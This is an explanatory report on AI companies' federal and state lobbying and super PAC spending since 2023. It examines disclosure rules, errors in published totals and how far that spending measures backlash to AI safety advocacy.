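# AI industry lobbying and super PAC spending since 2023 as a measure of backlash to AI safety advocacy

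## Why estimates of AI safety advocacy need a figure for opposition

AI safety advocacy tries to persuade governments to impose binding rules on the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, such as a duty to test models before release or to report dangerous incidents. Since 2023 it has become a regular part of American politics. Over the same period, AI companies and their investors have sharply increased their political spending, first on lobbyists and, from August 2025, also on election groups. Some of that money goes to fighting the rules that advocates want. It is harder to determine how much of it is backlash, meaning opposition that would have been absent or smaller without the advocacy or the legislation it won.

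A figure for opposition matters most to donors who fund advocacy. A donor who puts a value on a safety law has to subtract the cost of any opposition it provokes, or they will overestimate what their money achieves. Hardly anyone has a measured figure for that cost.

### The opposition term

A cost-effectiveness estimate compares the good a donor expects from a grant with the size of the grant. For advocacy, that good is usually estimated by multiplying the value of a law by the amount the grant raises its chance of passing. In a hypothetical case, a donor values a law at $50 million and a $1 million grant makes it five percentage points more likely to pass, so the expected benefit is $2.5 million. If the campaign also alarms the industry into a counter-campaign that weakens a second bill elsewhere, and the donor values that loss at $1 million, the expected benefit falls to $1.5 million.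 A loss of $2 million would reduce it to $500,000, which is less than the grant.

That subtraction is the opposition term, and it should include only resistance that the advocacy provoked. If a company would have spent the same amount fighting the bill regardless of who funded its supporters, the donor should already have accounted for that when estimating the bill's chance of passing, and subtracting it again counts it twice. The term therefore depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the advocacy, which nobody can observe.

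Without a figure for opposition, people guess. In October 2025 Eric Neyman, in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, estimated the value of giving to a New York state legislator's campaign for Congress. One of the model's seven inputs was a 10 per cent discount for the chance that more money for Bores would draw more money against him. Michael Dickens, in *Epistemic spot check*, thought the discount too low but had no evidence for a better one. Neyman's work was careful by the standards of the field, and a reader commented that public calculations that thorough were "vanishingly rare". Other inputs can also be guesses. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), published a funding plan, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, whose probabilities came mostly from gut feeling, according to a footnote.

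The need for a better figure for opposition is growing because the safety side expects more money. In *The Flood*, Leicht predicts that newly rich employees of AI companies will soon want to fund policy work but will find only a handful of organisations able to accept their money. Leicht thinks that filling these organisations "to the limit and beyond" could overextend them and invite a forceful backlash.

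Disclosed political spending seems the obvious replacement for a guess at the size of the opposition. The filings are public and dated, so an analyst can compare a jump in spending with the bill that came before it. The amounts are also in dollars, like the donor's own grant. The simplest figure to use is gross spending, meaning everything a company or group reports, whatever its purpose. Whether that is defensible depends first on what kind of money it is.

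### Three channels of money, and who uses them

Lobbying is paid work to influence officials directly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) counts both contacts with officials and the work that supports them, such as planning, research and coordination with other lobbyists. Lobbying firms and companies with in-house lobbyists report amounts and issues each quarter on Form LD-2. A company with in-house lobbyists need not register if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, but every large AI developer spends far more than that. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are among the big spenders on AI lobbying, which reached a record $130 million in 2025 according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic set company records for lobbying spending in the first quarter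 of 2026.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Under the Federal Election Commission's guidance, *Registering as a Super PAC*, these committees can take money from individuals, corporations, unions and other committees. They spend it mainly on independent expenditures, meaning uncoordinated advertising and similar spending that expressly supports or opposes a candidate. The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025, with backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards, followed some months later to counter it. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among Public First's donors.

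The third channel is the 501(c)(4) nonprofit, an advocacy organisation named after a section of the tax code. The IRS lets these groups lobby as their main activity and do some election work, as long as that is not their main activity. They no longer have to name their donors on their tax documents, according to Ballotpedia. Of the two networks, Leading the Future has a nonprofit called Build American AI, and Public First has one called Public First Action. Anthropic has given Public First Action millions of dollars on condition that none of it pays for election work, so a tally of election spending would miss the gift.

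Money can move between the channels. A nonprofit can give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as its donor. This is one reason the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* warns that disclosure does not always reveal the original source of the money. Some spending, such as donations to a presidential inauguration, falls outside all three channels. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by a group that wants tighter campaign finance law, dates the industry's heavy political giving to late 2024, when AI companies joined the rush to donate to President Trump's inauguration.

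### The laws in dispute, 2023 to 2026

The first federal measure was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their training activities and safety-test results to the government. It also directed the Commerce Department to draft rules under which American cloud companies would report large training runs by foreign customers (Federal Register, 2023). The order covered much more than catastrophic risk. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, a summary in a database of AI laws, mentions privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to work, so someone could object to the order without objecting to safety rules. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

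California's legislature passed the next bill, Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, its developer would have had to run safety tests and would have been liable for certain "critical harms", such as cyberattacks or help in making weapons of mass destruction. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an "intense lobbying campaign" against the bill by the technology industry, and *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) names OpenAI among the opponents. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

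The industry's allies then tried to block state regulation of AI through preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The Republican budget bill of 2025 contained a ten-year moratorium on such regulation. The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. The moratorium would have covered all of these, as well as any state law on catastrophic risk.

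Two state safety laws followed within six months. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers, but it does not include SB 1047's liability for critical harms. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores championed in the state legislature, became law in December 2025, as Neyman notes in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter's post, summarizes the act as requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish assessments of catastrophic risk and to plan for reducing it. The final text differs from earlier versions of the bill, so a company's lobbying against a draft does not reliably show its view of the final law.

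Federal efforts to override such laws have continued. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a House bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years. The bill would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. After Democrats won the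 November 2026 midterms, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard possible.

The White House meanwhile moved a little towards oversight. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. According to CPO Magazine, an earlier draft had more compulsory elements and a window of up to 90 days, but the administration dropped it in mid-May after technology executives called to object.

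### Three questions for the spending figures

The Campaign Legal Center puts donations from AI companies and their leading figures to super PACs and nonprofits at over $180 million before the 2026 midterms, but this total doesn't show direction, meaning whether a sum was spent for or against binding safety rules. The donors listed include both OpenAI's Brockman and Anthropic, who fund opposing networks. The total also doesn't show the safety share, the fraction of a spender's political money that concerns such rules rather than its other business. Leading the Future's spending is tied fairly closely to regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the purpose of the super PACs on that side as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The link is much looser for a company like Microsoft, which would keep a large lobbying staff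 in Washington even if nobody had ever proposed an AI safety bill.

Even money spent opposing safety rules may have little to do with safety advocacy. The counterfactual share is the fraction that would not have been spent without that advocacy, and it can't be determined from dates alone. Leading the Future appeared eleven months after the veto of SB 1047 and a month after the Senate struck out the moratorium, when neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had become law. The industry could have organised then because it faced a legislative threat, or simply because it had grown rich enough to copy a method that had worked for someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, and Leading the Future's strategy follows that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections for reasons unrelated to AI safety advocacy.

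In a study of competition between candidates, parties and outside groups, Kenkel and Meisels point out that spending by one side may prompt the other to spend more, which makes the effect of either side's money hard to estimate. For the same reason, a rise in industry spending after a rise in advocacy gives a donor some evidence that the industry is responding to the advocacy, but only weak evidence of how large the response is.

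The amount opponents spend often doesn't show how much harm they do. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the 2026 midterms, but that in the races where money could have changed the result, most of it went to losing candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) finds that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. A donor who counted each dollar of this spending as a dollar of damage to AI safety would overstate the harm from backlash to advocacy, because much of the advertising was wasted.

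Spending can also understate the opposition's influence. The phone calls of May 2026 cost almost nothing and may have turned a partly compulsory review of new models into a voluntary one. Super PACs can also influence politicians without spending money on their races. After Fairshake helped defeat Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary, other members of Congress had a reason to avoid the next fight over crypto regulation, and according to Neyman, the spending was meant to create that fear. If a legislator quietly declines to sponsor a safety bill for the same reason, that decision doesn't appear in any filing.

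## Federal lobbying reports and what they show since 2023

Federal lobbying reports are the only public record of AI companies' political spending that covers the whole period since 2023. The AI super PACs date from August 2025, so any assessment of whether spending rose after the fight over SB 1047 has to start with the lobbying reports. They contain a usable total for each company but very little about what the money was for.

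### What a company has to report

A company whose lobbying costs exceed the $16,000 threshold still doesn't have to register unless it employs someone who meets the narrow legal definition of a lobbyist. Under U.S. House of Representatives guidance, a lobbyist is someone who contacts officials more than once for a client and spends at least 20 per cent of their working time for that client on lobbying over any three months. Outside lobbying firms register separately for each client that pays them more than $3,500 a quarter. The quarterly report, Form LD-2, is due within 20 days of the end of each quarter.

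On the first page of the form, a lobbying firm enters its income from the client, and a company with in-house lobbyists enters its expenses. Both figures are good-faith estimates rounded to the nearest $10,000, although filers with less than $5,000 to report only tick a box. Anthropic (2026) entered $1,560,000 in its report for the first quarter of 2026.

On the remaining pages, the filer describes its lobbying under issue codes chosen from a fixed list, with a separate page for each code. Each page lists the specific issues, the chambers of Congress and federal agencies contacted, and the names of the lobbyists. AI has no code of its own. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the second quarter, uses seven codes, including those for the computer industry, science, defence, energy and labour. The computer industry and science pages list exactly the same issues, so counting pages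 or codes would not show how Anthropic divided its efforts.

Filers describe the specific issues in their own words. The guidance requires a bill number where there is a bill, and enough explanation for a reader to understand the issue without looking the bill up, but the descriptions can still be very general. One entry in Anthropic's report reads "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which could mean support for a safety law, opposition to one or a request for a technical change. The form has no field for the company's position or for the amount it spent on each issue. The same page also lists export controls, military procurement and health care, and the report gives a single total for them all.

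Lobbying reports also list the agencies contacted. Anthropic reported contacts with Congress and the White House in the first quarter of 2026, and added the Commerce and Treasury departments in the second. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, and the company's models went offline while it rushed to negotiate. Some of that quarter's record spending may have gone toward this dispute rather than any bill, but the form gives no way to check.

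### What the total includes and leaves out

A company's lobbying total must include the cost of the time spent by every employee who helps with lobbying, even those who do not meet the definition of a lobbyist. If a chief executive flies to Washington to press a senior official about a contract, the guidance requires the company to report a fair share of the salary and the plane ticket. The company must also include its payments to outside lobbying firms and the part of its trade association dues that the association spends on lobbying, but the total does not show these payments separately. ICCR, a coalition of investors that presses companies on social issues, complains that Nvidia names four trade associations it supports but does not disclose how much of its money they use for lobbying.

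Companies can also choose between definitions of lobbying. Method A uses the definitions in the lobbying law, which exclude state lobbying and "grassroots" lobbying, meaning appeals to the public to contact their representatives. Method B, for charities, and Method C, for businesses and trade associations, use tax code definitions, which include state and grassroots lobbying but cover contacts with fewer executive branch officials. A company that uses a tax method may not subtract its state and grassroots costs and must keep to that method for the whole calendar year.

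Comparisons between companies are less exact than they look because companies can use different reporting methods. Anthropic used Method A to report $1.56 million for the first quarter of 2026, while Nvidia (2026) used Method C to report $1.29 million. Nvidia's figure may therefore include state lobbying that Anthropic's excludes. A single company's figures can still be compared over time if it keeps the same method.

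Companies do not have to report some of what they spend to influence policy. In one of the guidance's examples, a company that wants a bypass built pays for advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. Under Method A, it has to report the cost of drawing up the plan but not the cost of placing the advertisements. A company could similarly spend millions on advertising against a safety bill and report almost none of it as lobbying.

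The 20 per cent rule creates another gap. The guidance describes a law firm with two lawyers working for the same client. One contacts officials but spends only 15 per cent of her time on lobbying, and the other spends 25 per cent of his time on it but contacts no officials. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays. Strategic advice can also go unreported. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence AI company that works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on its messaging. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody discloses the fees.

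### Seven companies since 2023

The most complete records of lobbying spending are for OpenAI and Anthropic. Legilist, a website that republishes lobbying filings, lists Anthropic's totals from the start of 2024. Ithildin, a research website, lists OpenAI's from the last quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. Ithildin's sum for OpenAI, $5.01 million, matches the figure published by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group.

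Most of the other figures in the table below come from press reports on the filings. Nvidia's 2025 total combines quarterly figures from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Meta's annual totals come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). For 2026, the first-quarter figures for Meta and Google come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

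Alphabet has two rows in the table because sources count its lobbying spending differently. Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, explains that Alphabet files through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube. For the first quarter of 2026, the campaign group Issue One reports $4.13 million for Alphabet, while Axios reports $2.9 million for Google. Issue One's figure probably includes more subsidiaries. The table's 2024 figures for Alphabet and Microsoft are calculated from Issue One's 2025 figures and percentage changes, as reported by Raw Story.

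Federal lobbying totals, in millions of dollars:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 (Q4 only) | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.02 | 1.20 | – |
| Anthropic | outside firms only | 0.72 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 | – |
| Nvidia | outside firms only | outside firms only | 3.92 (Q2 to Q4) | 1.29 | 1.25 | – |
| Meta | – | 24.2 | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
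| Alphabet (wider count) | – | about 14.8 | 16.62 | 4.13 | – | – |
| Alphabet (narrower count) | – | – | 13.10 | 2.9 | 3.57 | – |
| Microsoft | – | about 10.3 | 10.1 | about 2.4 | 2.69 | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | – | – | 1.3 (Q3 only) | – | – | – |

A dash means these sources give no separate figure. "Outside firms only" means the company had not yet registered lobbyists of its own, so its spending appears only in reports by the firms it hired. Anthropic registered in March 2024 and Nvidia at the end of March 2025.

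Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying has grown very fast. Anthropic reported $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024, $360,000 a year later and $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, nearly twenty times the first figure. OpenAI's spending rose from $340,000 to $560,000 to $1.2 million over the same period. Nvidia's has been less steady, tripling from $620,000 in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.9 million in the third, then falling to about $1.3 million by early 2026.

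Spending by the larger companies has changed much less. Meta spent $19 million in the first three quarters of 2026, down slightly from $19.8 million in the same months of 2025. Microsoft's spending fell by 2 per cent in 2025, while Alphabet's rose by 12 per cent on the wider count. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about as much as in previous years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Munis notes that lobbying by Big Tech has nearly doubled since 2020, so much of the growth came before AI safety bills were a serious prospect.

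Percentages overstate the importance of the labs' lobbying growth. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined lobbying rose by about $3.3 million between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Unless the two companies would otherwise have cut their spending, any new backlash to safety advocacy over the year added at most that amount to their federal lobbying totals. The increase is small next to the more than $180 million in donations to super PACs and nonprofits that the Campaign Legal Center counted. Part of it came from Anthropic, which opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, so the whole sum should not be counted as opposition to safety rules.

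Total federal lobbying spending at Meta, Google and Microsoft stayed flat, so these companies did not respond to AI safety bills by spending much more overall. They could still have increased their opposition, because a large lobbying team can move from privacy or tax bills to AI bills without costing any more.

### Why totals for AI lobbying disagree

Totals for lobbying by AI or technology companies in 2025 range from $71 million to almost $130 million, mainly because sources count different things.

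The largest figure comes from Bloomberg Government, which adds up the income of outside lobbying firms from every report that contains an AI keyword. The keywords include "machine learning" and "chatbot", but also "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". If a hospital chain pays a firm $200,000 mostly for work on health insurance, but the report also mentions AI, the full $200,000 counts. Bloomberg Government acknowledges this problem, which is unavoidable because firms do not have to divide their income by issue.

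The same analysis leaves out every report that a company files for itself, so it misses almost all of Meta's $26 million, except the fees of any outside firms whose reports mention AI. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid more to registered lobbying firms than Anthropic did, and the Recording Industry Association of America paid more than $1 million, about as much as Nvidia. Both groups represent the music business, and the recording industry's lobbyists were asking for stronger copyright protection against AI companies. The total for AI lobbying therefore includes spending that does not reflect the AI industry's opposition to regulation.

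The trend is more useful than the level. The income firms disclosed in these reports reached $37.2 million in the last quarter of 2025, up 38 per cent on a year earlier, and has come to nearly $300 million since the start of 2023. This shows that many more organisations now pay somebody to follow AI policy. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client", because AI now matters to every client. A later Bloomberg Government article rounds the total to $130 million, calls it "AI lobbying" and omits the explanation of the method.

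Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), citing Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), reports that 11 large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying. This total covers all subjects, including privacy, tax and app stores. It also includes the companies' in-house teams, which the Bloomberg Government figure leaves out. A separate Bloomberg Government figure, the $109 million in *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026), appears to be the same kind of total.

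Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories* gives a lower total for 2025, $71 million, because it covers fewer companies. It counts spending by Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Snap, X and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, but not by Anthropic or Amazon. Amazon spent $17.89 million in 2025, which is about half the difference between $71 million and $105 million.

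Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) changes the group again, reporting $20 million for the first quarter of 2026 from 11 companies and their trade associations. Munis's account of the figure leaves out that detail. Companies already have to report the part of their association dues that pays for lobbying, so adding the associations' own spending could count some of the same money twice. Issue One's 2025 total covers a different group, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

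Public Citizen, a consumer group, counts lobbyists, which avoids the problem of dividing up money. Its *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists reported working on AI at least once in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 168 per cent more than three years earlier. The search also covered autonomous vehicles and data centres, but 90 per cent of the lobbyists matched because their reports mentioned AI itself. A lobbyist who raised AI once counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found that software and services companies employed only 30 per cent of these lobbyists, and the rest came from industries such as health care, media, finance and defence.

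None of these figures is a good measure of opposition to safety rules. The individual companies' reports are a better starting point because an analyst can at least examine each company's positions. The reports also have to be added up correctly, and several published totals are added up incorrectly.

### Outside firms' fees counted twice

In October 2026 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, published *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, up 23 per cent from the previous quarter and 61 per cent from the same quarter of 2025.

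These percentages imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter of 2026, but the three companies' own totals add up to only $4.42 million ($1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI). The gap is smaller for the third quarter of 2025, where POGO's figures imply about $4.66 million and the companies' own totals add up to $3.83 million.

The likely cause is overlap between the reports. When OpenAI hires an outside firm such as Akin Gump, the firm reports the fee as income and lists OpenAI as the client. OpenAI must also include that fee in its own reported expenses. A search of the public database for OpenAI brings up both reports, and adding them together counts the fee twice. Ithildin makes this mistake. It adds $1.94 million in fees paid to three outside firms to OpenAI's own total of $5.01 million for 2023 to 2025 and gets about $6.95 million, which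 is 39 per cent too high.

The same mistake almost certainly explains a published figure for Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts the company's spending since 2023 at just over $5.1 million, including $210,000 in 2023. Anthropic's own reports for 2024 and 2025 add up to $3.85 million. With the $210,000 from 2023, when it used only outside firms, the total should be $4.06 million, about $1 million less than the Examiner's. The payments to three outside firms since 2023 that the article lists add up to roughly $1.2 million. Subtracting the $210,000 leaves about $1 million, almost exactly the difference between the two totals.

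ICCR's total for Nvidia shows a similar excess. ICCR puts the company's lobbying spending at $3.46 million for the first three quarters of 2025, but Nvidia's own reports for the second and third quarters add up to $2.52 million. Some of the $940,000 difference is legitimate, because Nvidia relied on outside firms until the end of March. The rest looks like fees that Nvidia had already included in its own reports.

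These cases can be used to test the explanation against POGO's figure for the third quarter of 2025. The Examiner's number for Anthropic that quarter is $170,000 above the company's own report. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites a Financial Times figure of $1.8 million for OpenAI in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's own reports total $1.18 million for that period, so the excess is about $310,000 a quarter. Nvidia's excess also averages about $310,000 a quarter. Together these come to $790,000, close to the $830,000 gap in POGO's figure. Two of the three amounts are averages that include other quarters, so the match may be partly luck, but it is hard to think of a better explanation.

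The evidence for 2026 is weaker. Outside fees would have had to double in a year to explain the whole $1.7 million gap in the second quarter. That is possible, since the companies' own lobbying was growing quickly and Anthropic had just hired another firm, Avenue Solutions. If POGO's figure for the third quarter of 2026 is too high by a similar proportion to its figures for the two earlier quarters, the three companies' own reports for that quarter would total between $5.4 million and $6.2 million, not $7.5 million.

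Double counting distorts growth rates less, provided that the same method is used for every period, but mixing methods can distort them badly. OpenAI's $2.22 million in the first half of 2026 is 23 per cent more than the Financial Times figure of $1.8 million, but 88 per cent more than OpenAI's own reports show for the first half of 2025. According to Digi.no, the Financial Times itself wrote in 2026 that OpenAI's spending had nearly doubled, which fits only the figure from OpenAI's reports.

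An analyst can avoid these errors by using a company's own reports where they exist and adding outside firms' reports only for the period before the company registered. That period is 2023 and the first weeks of 2024 for Anthropic, and everything up to the end of March 2025 for Nvidia. If a report was amended, the sum should include only the corrected total. For Anthropic's second quarter of 2025, for example, Legilist lists both the original $910,000 and the corrected $920,000.

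## State lobbying reports in California and New York

Most of the binding AI safety rules in the United States are state laws, so companies have fought over them mainly in Sacramento and Albany. The lobbying sums there are small. OpenAI spent just over $155,000 lobbying California officials in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), about a twentieth of what it spent in Washington. But lobbyists in both states generally have to name the bills they work on, so state reports can show who lobbied on SB 1047 or the RAISE Act. Entries in federal reports can be too vague to show this.

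### What lobbyists have to report

Companies that lobby in California file quarterly reports, which the state publishes in a database called Cal-Access. An organisation has to register if, for example, an employee spends a third of their time in any month talking to state officials to influence legislation, according to Alliance for Justice's *Practical Guidance* (2023). The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) gives the deadline for reports as one month after the quarter ends. Organisations that employ no lobbyist still have to report for any quarter in which they spend $5,000 or more to influence the state.

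The company's total combines the pay of its own lobbyists, fees to lobbying firms, hospitality for officials and "other payments to influence". The last category includes appeals to the public, such as mailings meant to get people to phone their legislators. A company's California total may therefore include the kind of large advertising campaign that its federal total could leave out. As with the federal reports, lobbying firms report the same fees separately, so adding their figures to the company's total would count those fees twice.

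California filers list the bills they "actively lobbied" by number or by a specific description. They are supposed to leave out bills they only monitored and bills that died before the quarter began. The manual's sample report shows a trade association spending $116,556.96 on five bills and a regulation, without a breakdown by item. The form has no box for support or opposition, but a few filers state their position anyway. California Target Book's *AB 1008*, which collects filings that mention that bill, shows that the California Land Title Association wrote "Oppose" beside SB 1047 in 2024.

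New York requires more frequent reports. *Bi-Monthly Reports of Certain Lobbyists* (2017), Justia's copy of the state's law, sets a two-month reporting cycle for lobbyists who expect to earn or spend more than $5,000 in a year. The Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government runs the public database. Some groups must also name anyone who gave them more than $2,500 for the lobbying, but the version of the law on the New York State Senate website exempts membership dues, so a trade association funded by dues can keep its funders' names out of the report.

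New York doesn't require lobbyists to report their positions on bills either. Reinvent Albany's *NY Should Report Lobbyists’ Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026), a post by a group that campaigns for open government, backs a bill that would. Lobbyists would have to report support, opposition, or one of two positions that depend on amendments. The state Senate passed the bill in 2026 but the Assembly did not, according to Reinvent Albany's *Statement on 2026 NYS Legislative Session and Transparency, Accountability, Corporate Subsidy Bills* (2026).

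A researcher can use either state's reports to work out what a company spent in each period, which bills it worked on and what it paid each outside firm. The researcher has to estimate how much the company spent on a single bill, and has to rely on letters, testimony or the press to learn whether the company supported or opposed it.

Searching by bill number can also return unrelated lobbying, because California filings don't say which legislative session a bill belongs to, and legislators can rewrite a bill completely while keeping its number. AB 1008 ended 2024 as a privacy bill, but in 2023 solar companies, zoos and the Distilled Spirits Council all listed that number, and an association of estate agents listed it alongside its lobbying on the western Joshua tree. Adding up every payment connected with AB 1008 would therefore give a meaningless total.

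### Who lobbied on SB 1047

The AI companies split over SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story*, a supporter's account, lists OpenAI, Meta and Google as opponents, Elon Musk's xAI as a supporter and Anthropic as a late supporter. Local News Matters reports that Meta told lawmakers the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and that the startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders wrote a letter opposing it. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Pluribus News reports that the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon, called it "based on science fiction fantasies".

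Some of this activity barely appears in the lobbying reports, or doesn't appear at all. Anthropic reported no state lobbying expenses in California until 2025, although its views on SB 1047 were well known in 2024. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, and spent nearly $140,000 on all its California lobbying that year.

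The larger companies listed SB 1047 among many other bills in their reports. According to filings republished by California Target Book, Microsoft listed it with 11 others in the second quarter of 2024, and Meta listed it in each of that year's first three quarters. The table shows what several clients paid outside firms that named SB 1047 in the third quarter, when the legislature passed the bill and Newsom vetoed it.

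| Client | Lobbying firm | Q2 2024 | Q3 2024 | Bills named in Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Axiom Advisors | $32,000 | $48,000 | 7 |
| Chamber of Progress | Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck | $15,000 | $45,000 | 10 |
| Amazon | California Advisors | $61,882 | $60,429 | 20 |
| Amazon | Boot Advocacy | $0 | $37,500 | 12 |
| Amazon | Campbell Strategy & Advocacy | $45,000 (SB 1047 not named) | $60,000 | 10 |
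| Amazon | Ballard Partners | $80,000 (SB 1047 not named) | $60,000 | 6 |
| Amazon | Pinnacle Advocacy | – | $34,500 | 6 |
| Thomson Reuters | Ellison Wilson Advocacy | $8,000 | $8,000 | 19 |

A dash means these sources give no figure. Amazon and Thomson Reuters appear because they lobbied on the bill, but their filings don't show which side they took.

### Whether spending followed the bill

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Five of the pairs in the table named it in both the second and third quarters, and their combined payments rose from about $117,000 to $199,000. The increase is consistent with clients paying more to lobby on the bill as it neared a final vote.

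However, overall lobbying spending rose that summer. CalMatters (2024) found that all interests together spent more than $131 million on lobbying in California in the second quarter and nearly $168 million in the third. Its nine-month total implies about $121 million for the first quarter. Legislators cast the last votes of a two-year session in the third quarter, so they were also deciding hundreds of other bills.

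Individual payments are also erratic. Firms report fees when they receive them, so Meta's apparent 50 per cent increase could be a $16,000 monthly retainer paid twice in one quarter and three times in the next. Axiom's cumulative totals show that Meta paid it an average of about $82,000 a quarter from January 2023 to March 2024, well above either figure in the table, so Meta was paying the firm less at the height of the fight than it had before.

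There is little sign that payments fell after the veto, though the evidence is thin. Amazon paid Ballard $80,000 in the second quarter, when the firm's report didn't mention SB 1047, then $60,000 in the third quarter and the same in the fourth, after the veto. The firm described its work identically in the last two reports, so it may have copied the text. Ballard appears to be on a general retainer, which doesn't end when one bill is defeated.

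### From a quarterly total to a figure for one bill

Meta spent nearly $366,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2024, according to LAist. That is the most it could have spent on SB 1047 that quarter, but its report lists 30 bills, including some on social media and payments to news publishers, and one set of privacy regulations. Any estimate of the amount spent on SB 1047 therefore depends heavily on how the total is divided.

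The simplest method is an equal split. Dividing $366,000 by 31 gives about $11,800 for SB 1047.

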